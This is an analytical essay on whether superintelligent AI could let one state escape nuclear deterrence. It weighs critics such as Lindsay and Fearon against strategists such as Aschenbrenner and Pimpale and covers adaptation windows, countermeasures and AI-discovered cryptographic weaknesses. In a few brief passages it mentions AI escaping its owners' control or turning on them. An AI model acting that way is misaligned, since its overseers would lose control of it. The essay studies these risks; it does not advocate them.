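One of Lindsay's main examples is *Genesis*, a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Lindsay finds the book's chapter on security "riddled with contradiction". On page 109, AI will become "a key determinant of order in the world", but on page 124 it is "an unselectively destabilizing force". On page 115, leaders will be unable to trust their most solid intelligence, but on page 128 machines will kill with great precision and little uncertainty. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), and Lindsay suggests that this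 is why stories about AGI can predict anything.

The passages are in tension, but they don't contradict each other in the way the rule requires. A technology can upset an old order and then shape the new one, and leaders can distrust their intelligence reports in a world of accurate weapons. Lindsay does identify a real weakness, because a theory that predicts both anarchy and hegemony is hard to test. The criticism is weaker against writers who say which conditions would lead to which result, as Bostrom does for the speed of takeoff.

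Lindsay also asks who gains from these predictions. He cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that cumulative investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and McKinsey's forecast that the bill will exceed $5 trillion by 2030. The prospect of AGI helps AI companies sell their products, and the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory helps defence contractors sell weapons. He adds that the safety rules some AI companies call for would make it harder for new firms to compete with them.

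Such motives are a good reason to check the claims, but they do not show that they are false. The motives also fit some people better than others. Katzke and Futerman set out the case for dominance to argue against racing. RAND's programme on AGI helped to commission Fearon's sceptical chapter, and its donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have both long funded work on the dangers of advanced AI.

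His deeper argument is about judgment. Military writers often describe decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can use statistics to fill in missing data, but Lindsay argues that goals, values and meanings guide the whole cycle and that only people can supply them. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn".

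But a state that wanted to dominate others would prefer to supply the goals itself. Its leaders could decide they wanted a province or a rival's surrender, and have an AI with no goals of its own design the weapons and plan the campaign. If judgment means choosing aims, Lindsay could be right about it and AI could still bring victory. If judgment also means reading a confused situation and choosing what to do, it is a skill, and only experience will show how much of it AI can acquire.

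Progress since November 2025 has made Lindsay's forecast much harder to defend. He called it "a big if" whether people could leave the loop of AI development entirely, but by January 2026 AI was doing most of the programming for Anthropic's products. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports an expert's reply that a recent breach involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face did not prove it. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop.

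Altman has a financial interest in such claims, and what he forecasts has not happened. But Lindsay put the chance at approximately zero for 2041 as well as for 2027. The 2041 estimate requires near-certainty that no method developed over the next 15 years will succeed, and the recent pace of progress gives no grounds for that certainty.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Lindsay defines AGI. His near-zero estimate is for a single system that exceeds people in every area of cognition, which is close to what others call superintelligence. He accepts that AI will outperform people at many specific tasks. A system could fall short of his standard and still do most of the research a military needs.

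The other critics do not need Lindsay's premise. Weisiger says he is not equipped to judge how likely AGI is, and Fearon says his arguments do not depend critically on how soon it arrives. Some of Lindsay's own warnings do not depend on the premise either. He fears that governments will overestimate military AI and stumble into long wars that it fails to win, which could happen at any level of AI capability below what its buyers expect.

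### Who calls the error determinism

The word "determinism" is rare in these critics' work. Weisiger and Lindsay do not use it in their essays. Fearon uses it only for Laplacian determinism, the idea that the complete state of the world at one moment fixes everything that happens afterwards. The editors of Kreps and colleagues do use the term, but they do not accuse any named AI strategist of determinism.

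James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, comes closer to a direct accusation. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), he wrote that the institutions that shaped ideas about superintelligence put technological determinism ahead of social context. His main target is the belief that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. He argues that executives talk about progress as if it were a natural force, which hides the decisions and investments behind it, and that repeated predictions attract the money and researchers that help them come true.

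In Heilbroner's terms, O'Sullivan attacks the idea that technology develops in a fixed order, whereas Weisiger's and Fearon's arguments count against the idea that it determines who holds power. Someone could accept the first idea and reject the second, thinking that AGI is inevitable but would change little in war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang lean the other way, since they think that superintelligence might give one state a monopoly on power but that rivals can stop the project.

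O'Sullivan does connect the ideas when he discusses the race with China. He thinks the belief that whoever is first will dominate permanently makes racing look patriotic and rules out cooperation or restraint. But his essay is about why people find the belief useful, and he offers no military argument against it.

### Which claims the charge fits

AI strategists can reply that their claims are conditional and that the critics attack a caricature. But a conditional claim can still be determinist. "If you drop this glass, it will break" is conditional, yet it treats the break as certain once the glass is dropped. The strategists' claims are determinist if they imply that people could not change the outcome after the leader has met the stated conditions.

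| Claim | What could still prevent dominance | Does the charge fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance | The leader might lose its lead or lose control of its AI | Yes, because a rival can do nothing once the leader has met these conditions |
| AI 2027: the leading country gains a decisive advantage "by default" | The countries might make a deal, or the AI might escape control | Partly, because "by default" allows for exceptions |
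| Bostrom: the first superintelligence would probably dominate after a short takeoff | Its owners might decide not to use the advantage | No |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: a state might gain a strategic monopoly | Rivals might sabotage the project | No |
| Katzke and Futerman: superintelligence is decisive only if it defeats nuclear deterrents | A rival's deterrent might survive | No |

Aschenbrenner's claim fits the charge only in its most confident form, and not where he calls a decisive advantage merely likely.

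Katzke and Futerman avoid the charge of determinism by claiming only that a state would be open to attack if superintelligence defeated its deterrent. But that is true almost by definition, so it does little to show how likely dominance is. All the uncertainty is about whether superintelligence would defeat the deterrent, and Fearon and the advocates of racing disagree about that.

The critics sometimes attack an exaggerated version of the claim. Lindsay writes that Aschenbrenner imagines AGI providing a decisive and overwhelming military advantage, but Aschenbrenner makes that claim about superintelligence. Lindsay also quotes AI 2027's unanswered "what if" questions at length as examples of fear about AGI, but they are not predictions. Weisiger argues against perfect strategies and perfectly persuasive propaganda, which few AI strategists promise. Fearon addresses the conditional claim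 more directly by asking how likely dominance is and whether that likelihood justifies a race.

"Determinism" is therefore a fair name for the claim that the leader would win whatever others did. Most AI strategists, however, accept that greater capability might not produce the expected outcome, and the critics think they underestimate how often it would fail to. If the critics are right, "overconfidence" would be a better name for this more common error.

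### The same charge against nuclear-revolution theory

AI strategists could also make the same charge against Fearon. He thinks one technology, the nuclear weapon, has largely settled whether great powers can conquer each other. This idea comes from the theory of the nuclear revolution, which the political scientists Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser helped develop. According to the theory, once two states have a second-strike capability, neither can win a war between them, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). More weapons then bring no benefit, and challenges to the existing order are bound to fail, so arms races and crises should fade.

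Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) describes the theory's core ideas as a logical "straightjacket" that leaves rational leaders very few choices. Green objects that the Cold War superpowers "don't appear to have believed it". In the later Cold War, the United States sought weapons that could destroy much of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, periodically attempted missile and civil defence, and planned for a long nuclear war. A decade of arms control talks achieved little more than very high limits on weapon numbers.

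Defenders of the theory usually blamed this behaviour on generals and hawkish politicians who pursued their own interests. Green argues instead that leaders had sensible reasons to compete. The nuclear balance was delicate, he says, because new technology might upset it and neither side could be sure where it stood. In his reply to the reviews in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), he says that declassified documents from three administrations repeatedly show civilian leaders making these decisions. Glaser argues in his review that the balance was less delicate than Green claims and that Green underestimates the influence of the armed forces.

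Lieber and Press make a broader attack in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, a second book from 2020, arguing that intense competition has continued throughout the nuclear age. According to a review from Air University Press, they hold that nuclear stalemate is difficult to achieve and may not last. They argue that the Soviet Union could not be sure of retaliating until 1962 at the earliest, 13 years after its first nuclear test. They expect new technology, including AI, to weaken deterrence further.

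Lieber had already made the general case in *War and the Engineers: The Primacy of Politics over Technology* (2008), where he rejects the idea that new technology, especially nuclear weapons, can change the fundamentals of political competition. This comes close to accusing nuclear-revolution theorists of technological determinism.

The two books from 2020 help AI strategists in one way, because if ordinary improvements in sensors and accuracy can threaten a nuclear deterrent, superintelligence might do so much faster. But the books also offer historical evidence that states kept competing when a technology seemed to make competition pointless. A writer who uses this evidence against Fearon cannot easily assume that rivals would give up once one state had superintelligence.

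Lieber and Press have faced a similar complaint themselves. In *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of their book, Craig and Amadae (2021) object that Lieber and Press treat the number of weapons needed to deter an enemy as a purely technical question rather than a policy choice. Craig and Amadae argue that political reasons, not new Soviet weapons, led the United States in the 1970s to adopt a strategy of fighting and winning a nuclear war.

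### How much of the theory Fearon needs

Fearon can accept much of this criticism, because he relies on only a small part of the theory. He does not predict an end to arms races or crises. He says major armed conflict between nuclear powers remains possible, and its outcome would depend on which side would run greater nuclear risks. If AGI weakened a state's deterrent, he would expect the state to build new weapons to restore it. American and Soviet competition in the 1970s is therefore evidence against a stronger theory than his. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, similarly thinks Green's book depends on a "straw-man version" of the theory.

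Fearon does need the claim that conquering a nuclear power is too dangerous as long as some of its weapons would probably survive an attack. The theory's opponents largely don't dispute this. Craig and Amadae note that Lieber and Press seem to accept that fear of nuclear war explains why great powers have stopped trying to conquer each other. In Talmadge and colleagues, the political scientist Fiona Cunningham points out that Green does not challenge the theory's view that a larger or better arsenal brings no advantage in bargaining during crises and wars.

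Craig and Amadae add historical evidence. During the Berlin and Cuban crises, the United States had massive nuclear superiority and still made major concessions to avoid war. After the Cold War, its lead over other states was unprecedented in modern history, yet it could not safely invade Russia or China or even seriously coerce them. Craig and Amadae grant for the sake of argument that the United States may soon be able to win a nuclear war. Their case therefore rests on how leaders behave, while Fearon's rests mainly on how hard a disarming strike would be.

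The two arguments support each other, but the historical evidence is limited to leaders who feared a war. American leaders in 1962 had good reason to think they would lose cities, so we cannot infer from their caution what leaders would do if they trusted an AI system that put the risk close to zero. Fearon thinks they should not trust such an estimate, because nobody could test it. Even if he is right, they might trust it anyway, since leaders have started wars on worse evidence.

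Fearon sounds like a determinist in some sentences. In others, he calls mutual vulnerability "extremely hard to reliably escape" and limits his claim to states whose forces are "properly configured". These are claims of the weak kind, about odds under stated conditions. They also leave room for human choice, since governments have to decide to hide, protect and replace their weapons. Cunningham makes the same point about the Cold War when she describes maintaining MAD as a policy choice based on "a delicate fact".

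Fearon overstates his case when he concludes that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution", since he has argued only that repeal is unlikely. Aschenbrenner overstates the opposite case when he moves from "likely" to "no contest". Fearon's qualified claim is easier to defend, but it gives little reassurance to a state with a small or badly protected arsenal, which would have to fix that weakness before a rival could exploit it.

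## Whether a threatened state could adapt in time

A nuclear power whose deterrent is weakening stays safe if it repairs the weakness before a rival can exploit it. Suppose the rival is ready to use a new weapon A months after starting work on it. The defender notices the danger d months after that work starts and needs another r months to respond, so it is protected after d + r months. The rival's window of advantage therefore lasts d + r − A months, and there is no window if the result is zero or less.

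The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Case | A | d | r | Window of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow programme | 24 | 6 | 12 | None: the defender is ready 6 months early |
| Fast programme | 6 | 3 | 12 | 9 months |
| Fast programme that the defender notices only when the weapon is ready | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 months |
| Fast programme, with half the response prepared beforehand | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 months |
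| Fast programme that sabotage delays by 6 months | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 months |

In the slow programme, the defender finishes six months before the attacker (month 18 against month 24), but in the fast one it finishes nine months after (month 15 against month 6). Secrecy can matter more than speed, because a defender that learns of a weapon only when it is ready remains exposed for as long as its response takes, even if the attacker needed ten years to build the weapon.

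The calculation assumes that the response works and that the threatened state has only one weapon to counter. If the leading state produced a new weapon every few months, the threatened state would have to race to counter each one. But a period of vulnerability helps an attacker only if the attacker knows about it and trusts the weapon enough to use it.

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026) is an interview with two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. A fast takeoff or slow governments could make this happen, opening "windows of vulnerability". He and Lalwani still expect deterrence to survive, largely because so many countermeasures are already available.

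### Countermeasures a nuclear power could prepare

Fearon lists most of these countermeasures in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues and stresses that a state does not need AGI to use them. If he is right, Amodei's assumption that only comparable AI could protect a defender is wrong for nuclear forces. How much each measure helps depends on whether a state can put it in place before the threat appears.

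Decoys increase the number of targets an attacker must find and hit. If a state has 100 missile trucks and 900 convincing imitations, the attacker has to destroy 1,000 vehicles or work out which ones are real. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that decoys and other deceptions can make a disarming strike arbitrarily difficult. A state can build decoys years in advance, but it can only design them to fool sensors it knows about. An imitation truck with the right shape and heat might not fool a sensor that detects something the truck's designers never considered.

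States with missile submarines, mobile launchers or bombers already disperse them routinely and could send out more at short notice. Fearon relays a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. A state with too few submarines or mobile launchers could not build more after a short warning, because construction takes years.

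Air gaps can protect command systems from hacking. Fearon notes that nuclear states must already use them extensively, and he recommends using them much more rigorously. This mostly takes inspections, rewiring and stricter procedures, so a state can do it in peacetime without knowing what form an attack would take. But orders to submarines and some mobile launchers must travel by radio or sound. For these, Fearon suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If the tables are truly random and nobody uses a code twice, no amount of computing power can break the message, although a spy could still copy the table.

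A state can also deliver nuclear weapons by means other than ordinary missiles. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles and orbiting weapons that change course unpredictably, underwater drones released near ports, and small bombs smuggled into an enemy's cities. He points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances below any missile shield.

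These alternatives are hard to improvise. According to Fearon, Russia's interest in them seems to stem partly from the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, still describes Poseidon as under development. Russia may not have hurried, since its existing missiles could overwhelm American defences, but a state that began such a project only after learning of a perfect shield could be exposed for a long time. Smuggling bombs would be quicker but far more dangerous, because the target might treat finding one as the start of a war.

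Other quick measures carry risks too, such as authorising officers to retaliate if the government is destroyed, or automating part of the decision. Britain's prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" for submarine commanders to open if contact with the government is lost. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, which Russia reportedly still has. In 2022, North Korea declared that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such arrangements discourage an attack on a state's leaders, but they make it easier for a false alarm or technical fault to start a nuclear war. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a deterrent may bring new dangers as well as costs.

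### Why deterrence would probably survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider submarines the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. The oceans are vast, and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels far enough to be useful, but changing water conditions distort it and ships add noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. AI could combine readings from thousands of sensors and direct fleets of underwater drones, but an attacker would still have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

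They think mobile missiles are more exposed. Satellites and aircraft already collect more images than human analysts can examine, and China parades many of its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. AI does well at tasks like finding known vehicles in a large collection of images, and even partial success could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. A defender can respond cheaply by moving launchers at night or under cloud, driving them faster, hanging netting over roads and building decoys. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites, though that would be a serious provocation.

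They regard a cyberattack on command systems as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Even a temporary failure of those systems might give the attacker time to destroy the remaining launchers and submarines. But the attacker could not rehearse the attack on the real network without risking discovery and war, and it could not be sure that the defender had no backup system.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that even a strike that was 95 percent effective would be a terrible gamble. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, it would leave 30. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers using tiny drones to block missile launchers with small explosions. Aschenbrenner suggested something similar with mouse-sized drones. Delaney expects such an attack to miss some weapons, potentially leaving dozens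 of warheads available for retaliation.

Even a perfect search might not lead to an attack. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe them and then order hundreds or thousands of nuclear launches. Lalwani doubts that a president would be sure enough to do so.

This argument is strong when an attack would be unprovoked. It is weaker in a crisis, when a leader who expects to be attacked anyway may weigh a risky first strike against being attacked rather than against peace. Fearon also thinks that mutual fear in a crisis or at the start of a war is more likely to cause a first strike than a calculated bid for dominance. A threatened state would therefore be most vulnerable if a crisis occurred during a rival's window of advantage.

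Winter-Levy also distinguishes threats by how easily a rival can see them. If a state filled the ocean with sensors or built a vast missile shield, others could notice and respond. If it used AI to get more out of data it already collected, there might be nothing for others to see. This makes better analysis a greater danger than one would expect from its modest hardware, because a threatened state can't always count on factories and construction sites for warning and may learn of the threat too late.

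For this reason, Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to act before they detect a specific threat. They recommend reviewing nuclear systems now for weaknesses that AI could exploit, especially in cyberspace. They also recommend bringing AI researchers and nuclear experts together, since the two groups seldom talk. This work shortens any later response, and a state loses little if the threat never arrives.

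### What the war in Ukraine shows about adaptation

The best recent evidence of fast adaptation comes from Ukraine, where both armies have used the jamming and netting that Weisiger describes against drones. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides began guiding some drones through thin fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot affect. Nets still work against these drones, so a simple defence can stay effective for longer than a sophisticated one.

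According to the Modern War Institute, both armies have also deployed large numbers of decoys that imitate the appearance, radar reflection and heat of real equipment, so that the enemy wastes ammunition on them. These methods require little advanced technology, which supports the claim that a defender can sometimes counter a new weapon without matching it.

But Weisiger gives no figures for how long either side took to respond, so although his account shows that countermeasures appear, it doesn't show that they appear within weeks or months of a new weapon. Ukraine and Russia are also fairly evenly matched in drone technology, so their contest is weak evidence of what would happen if one side were many years ahead.

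The war in Ukraine is better evidence about adaptation in a long conventional war than about adaptation to a surprise attack on a nuclear arsenal. Armies in Ukraine see the same weapons repeatedly, so they can examine wreckage, try a countermeasure and correct it after the next attack. A state under a disarming strike would need its countermeasures to work the first time, against a weapon it might never have seen in use. The attacker would be in a similar position, because it could not test its weapon against the real target.

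### Whether rivals would notice in time

Delaney sets out the argument that takeoff would be slow enough for rivals to respond. Progress would be rapid by historical standards, but the early stages, when AI starts to automate AI research, would probably be slow enough for other states to notice. A very fast takeoff might surprise everyone, but one lasting months to years would probably give China time to see US progress and react. The same reasoning would apply if China were ahead.

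He makes an exception for a sudden jump in capability, for example after a breakthrough in algorithms. China might then learn of it too late. He thinks such a jump would be surprising because AI has improved fairly steadily so far. This steady progress is reasonable evidence about the near future, but in an intelligence explosion the trend would change once AI systems do the research.

"Months to years" also covers cases with very different results. If a state takes three months to notice a threat and 12 to respond, as in the table, a threat that takes 24 months to arrive creates no window, while one that takes six months creates a nine-month window. Delaney's argument supports the claim that rivals would probably notice, but doesn't show that they would finish responding in time.

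A warning may also be too vague to guide a specific response. Delaney points out that spies can report how good an American model is, but nobody can easily predict what an unprecedented technology will do. He adds that influential people in China appear more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so the Chinese government might watch closely and still draw the wrong conclusion. A vague warning is enough for general precautions, such as sending more submarines to sea, but a state can't design a decoy against a new sensor without knowing what the sensor detects.

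According to the Modern War Institute article, governments might well fail to recognise superintelligence when it arrived. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly was over until they saw further evidence. Neither the first superintelligence nor the start of rapid self-improvement by AI systems is likely to leave a comparable physical trace. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek both surprised Americans who were watching their rivals closely.

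The leading state would face the same uncertainty. According to the article, a lead in finding hidden weapons would be brief and hard to measure while it lasted, partly because AI would also help the side that hides them. For instance, underwater drones could imitate missile submarines, and false images could confuse automated analysis. A leading state that could not tell whether an attack would succeed would have less reason to risk one. However, it might also wrongly believe that an attack would succeed, so uncertainty does not reliably prevent war.

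A threatened state can try to slow the leader down instead of speeding up its own response. Delaney lists options ranging from cyberattacks on datacenters to missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics. He estimates a 25 percent chance that the threat of such attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it then acts, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. A six-month delay would shorten the nine-month window in the table to three months, but only if the defender used the extra time to prepare.

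### How far China is behind in AI

Delaney argues that the outcome of the race depends on the gap between American and Chinese capabilities, and that reaching a particular milestone first would not decide it. If China's AI always remained nearly as good as America's, China would be unlikely to lose its power even if the United States built superintelligence a week earlier.

In late 2026, the strongest public Chinese models are a few months behind the strongest American ones. How much that lag matters depends on how fast AI improves. In a gradual takeoff, China would have similar tools for designing countermeasures, but in a very fast one, the same few months could leave it with considerably less capable AI.

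China has several ways to keep up. It can develop its own methods, as DeepSeek did, or use research and models that others publish. It could also steal an American model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Delaney thinks theft might remain possible deep into an intelligence explosion if the leading companies protect their models badly. Chinese developers can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires only the answers, so a company that sells access to its model will find it hard to prevent distillation entirely.

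Distillation works poorly when a company keeps its best model to itself. The leading laboratories have stronger models than those they sell, so a comparison of public models can understate America's lead. Delaney also mentions that China has fewer advanced chips and might be unable to compete even with identical models. A country that can run only a tenth as many copies of a stolen model can do less research and run fewer simulations with it. Copying therefore makes a lasting American lead less likely, but it does not ensure that China could respond in time.

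### A surprise in cryptography

In December 2026, governments and companies had to respond quickly to a discovery made with advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies informed the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

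They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the three American agencies likewise see no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery as new and valid. The centre said the discovery concerns algorithms in current use but declined to name them.

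The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency responsible for civilian cryptographic standards. These standards specify algorithms that should resist a future quantum computer. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the government's warning to separate Anthropic research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the standards but offers no practical way to break them. The companies have since said that the two matters are unrelated. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) had already urged readers to treat them separately.

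Defenders happened to have a replacement already. According to NIST's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the agency released three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after a selection process of several years. NIST was preparing for quantum computers, but the standards also avoid the newly found weaknesses because they rely on different mathematics. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the switch was already under way. Green made an exception for the possibility of AI undermining all the hard problems on which such cryptography depends.

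The public also had some warning. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reported that Claude had helped to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and to find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but they showed that AI might soon weaken other algorithms.

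Installing the replacement takes much longer than announcing it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that after the December discovery, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. According to Otto, Google's target is 2029, and an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. An update to *NIST IR 8547* (2024), which describes NIST's transition plans, says the 2030 date covers only high-value and high-impact federal systems.

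| Organisation or systems | Date for completing the switch |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Google | 2029 |
| High-value and high-impact US federal systems | 2030 |
| Other US federal systems | 2035 |

Past experience gives little reason to expect everyone to move faster. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Cybersecurity Center Outlines Roadmap for Secure Migration* (2025) reports that replacing SHA-1, an older algorithm used to check that data has not been altered, took years, and in some cases more than a decade. Organisations often do not know where they use an algorithm, and some equipment cannot be updated.

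Suppose a hostile state finds the same weaknesses in December 2027, a year after the warning. A company that completes its switch in June 2027 will not be exposed, but a government agency that finishes in December 2030 will be exposed for three years. Both learned of the problem on the same day and had the same replacement, so the difference comes entirely from how long they take to install it.

Some of the damage would be impossible to repair. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quoted in Tsai, 2026). New encryption protects future messages, but it cannot protect copies that an adversary has already made. Information that must stay secret for 20 years may therefore be exposed even if its owner changes algorithms before anyone can decrypt it.

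Defenders were warned in this case, which is encouraging, but the case may be a poor guide to a military contest. The people who found the weaknesses wanted defenders to know about them, and Martin reports that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. A state seeking dominance would have strong reason to keep such a discovery secret, and its rivals might notice only after an attack, or never. Nuclear forces that relied on a vulnerable algorithm for their radio links could be exposed without their commanders knowing, whereas forces using Fearon's printed codes would be safe from this kind of discovery.

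Companies that specialise in this work recommend crypto-agility, which means knowing where each algorithm is used and having a plan to replace it without stopping the system. Otto quotes the security company Keyfactor, which sells such services, as saying that this will be hardest for operators of critical infrastructure with little money or staff. An organisation can do much of the work before it knows which algorithm will fail, and this could save enough time for it to respond early enough.

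## Whether a superintelligence would out-adapt its opponents

A countermeasure protects a state only until its rival finds a way around it. AI strategists therefore answer the argument from adaptation by pointing out that adapting is intellectual work. They argue that a state with superintelligence would foresee many countermeasures before its opponents built them and overcome the rest faster than its opponents could replace them. If so, the nets and decoys in Ukraine show only how adaptation works when the two sides are about equally capable.

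### The argument for faster adaptation

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, develops this argument for a nuclear contest. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he imagines that either the United States or China is well ahead in AI by the mid-2030s. The leading country's AI systems need not be superintelligent. They work around the clock, share what they learn, and do most of the design work on new weapons.

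Pimpale accepts that the defender starts with an advantage, because keeping some ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than destroying all of it. But while the defender prepares countermeasures, the attacker prepares counter-countermeasures, and the side with better AI research completes each round sooner. He estimates that a state could escape mutual deterrence two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

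Adapting quickly may not be enough to keep an attacker ahead. Suppose the defender fields a new countermeasure every year and the attacker overcomes each one in four months. The attacker has the advantage for eight months of every year. But if the defender can field a different countermeasure every four months, the attacker always faces one it has not yet overcome. To gain an advantage, the attacker needs to anticipate countermeasures or overcome each one before the next arrives.

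The attacker also has to succeed at more things than the defender. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) lists six requirements that the attacker must meet simultaneously. It must keep the defender from launching on warning, destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. The defender is safe if it can make the attacker fail badly enough at any one of the six.

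Delaney suggests that a state with a large enough lead could also use its AI to interfere with a rival's AI development while building up its own industry and armed forces. The rival would then adapt more slowly than its talent and computing power would otherwise allow, perhaps without knowing why.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose work has influenced how leading AI developers picture the future, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that AI could begin to threaten nuclear deterrence at about the point where it automates its own improvement, which is when he expects change to be fastest. A defender would then face a rival whose abilities were changing from month to month.

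### Whether earlier weapons are a fair comparison

AI strategists also object to the historical cases that critics use. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence survived long-range missiles, multiple warheads and the hydrogen bomb because each arrived slowly enough for rivals to respond. If the United States had fully developed an intercontinental missile by the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine, the essay argues, American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Automated military research might bring several advances of this size within a few years.

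Ben Zweibelson objects on different grounds in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*. A nuclear weapon does only what its designers built it to do, whereas an AGI could redesign itself and find new ways to achieve its goals. He concludes that results against human opponents don't predict how a war against a more intelligent opponent would go.

These objections weaken any argument of the form "every wonder weapon so far has met a countermeasure". But a superintelligence is more like the Manhattan Project than the bomb it produced, because the project's scientists could innovate. The useful historical question is how states have fared against rivals with much better research.

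During the Cold War, superior American research put the Soviet nuclear deterrent in some danger. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new and very accurate MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States could also detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines. Later in the decade, the Soviet Union deployed missiles on trucks and trains, against which the accuracy of the MX was much less useful. The Soviet Union did not have to match American technology to do this, but it needed several years.

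If past wars are no guide to superintelligence, AI strategists lose evidence too. Aschenbrenner relies on the Gulf War, and Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the conquistadors, but people fought on both sides of those wars too. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* suggests that the closest parallel may be the early Cold War, when several powerful technologies arrived together. Governments needed decades, new academic disciplines and a lot of luck to adjust to them. They might have to make a similar adjustment to superintelligence in a few years.

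Zweibelson's argument also makes it less certain that a *state* with AGI would dominate. An AGI, unlike a bomb, might be able to change its own purposes, and he warns that such an AGI could turn on its owners.

### What foresight cannot supply

If a superintelligence can foresee anything, no countermeasure will work, and the discussion turns into what Fearon calls "AGI Calvinball". In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he looks instead for things no amount of intelligence could predict.

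A random choice is the simplest example of something that greater intelligence does not help predict. Suppose a state hides a mobile launcher in one of 20 shelters and picks the shelter by rolling a fair 20-sided die in a closed room. An attacker that can strike five shelters has a 25 percent chance of hitting the launcher. That chance is the same however intelligent the attacker is, though doubling the number of warheads would raise it to 50 percent. If the state hides ten launchers this way, each among its own 20 shelters, and the attacker strikes five shelters in each group, the chance of hitting all ten is about one in a million.

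The Carter administration planned to use this principle by moving 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. The Reagan administration cancelled the plan.

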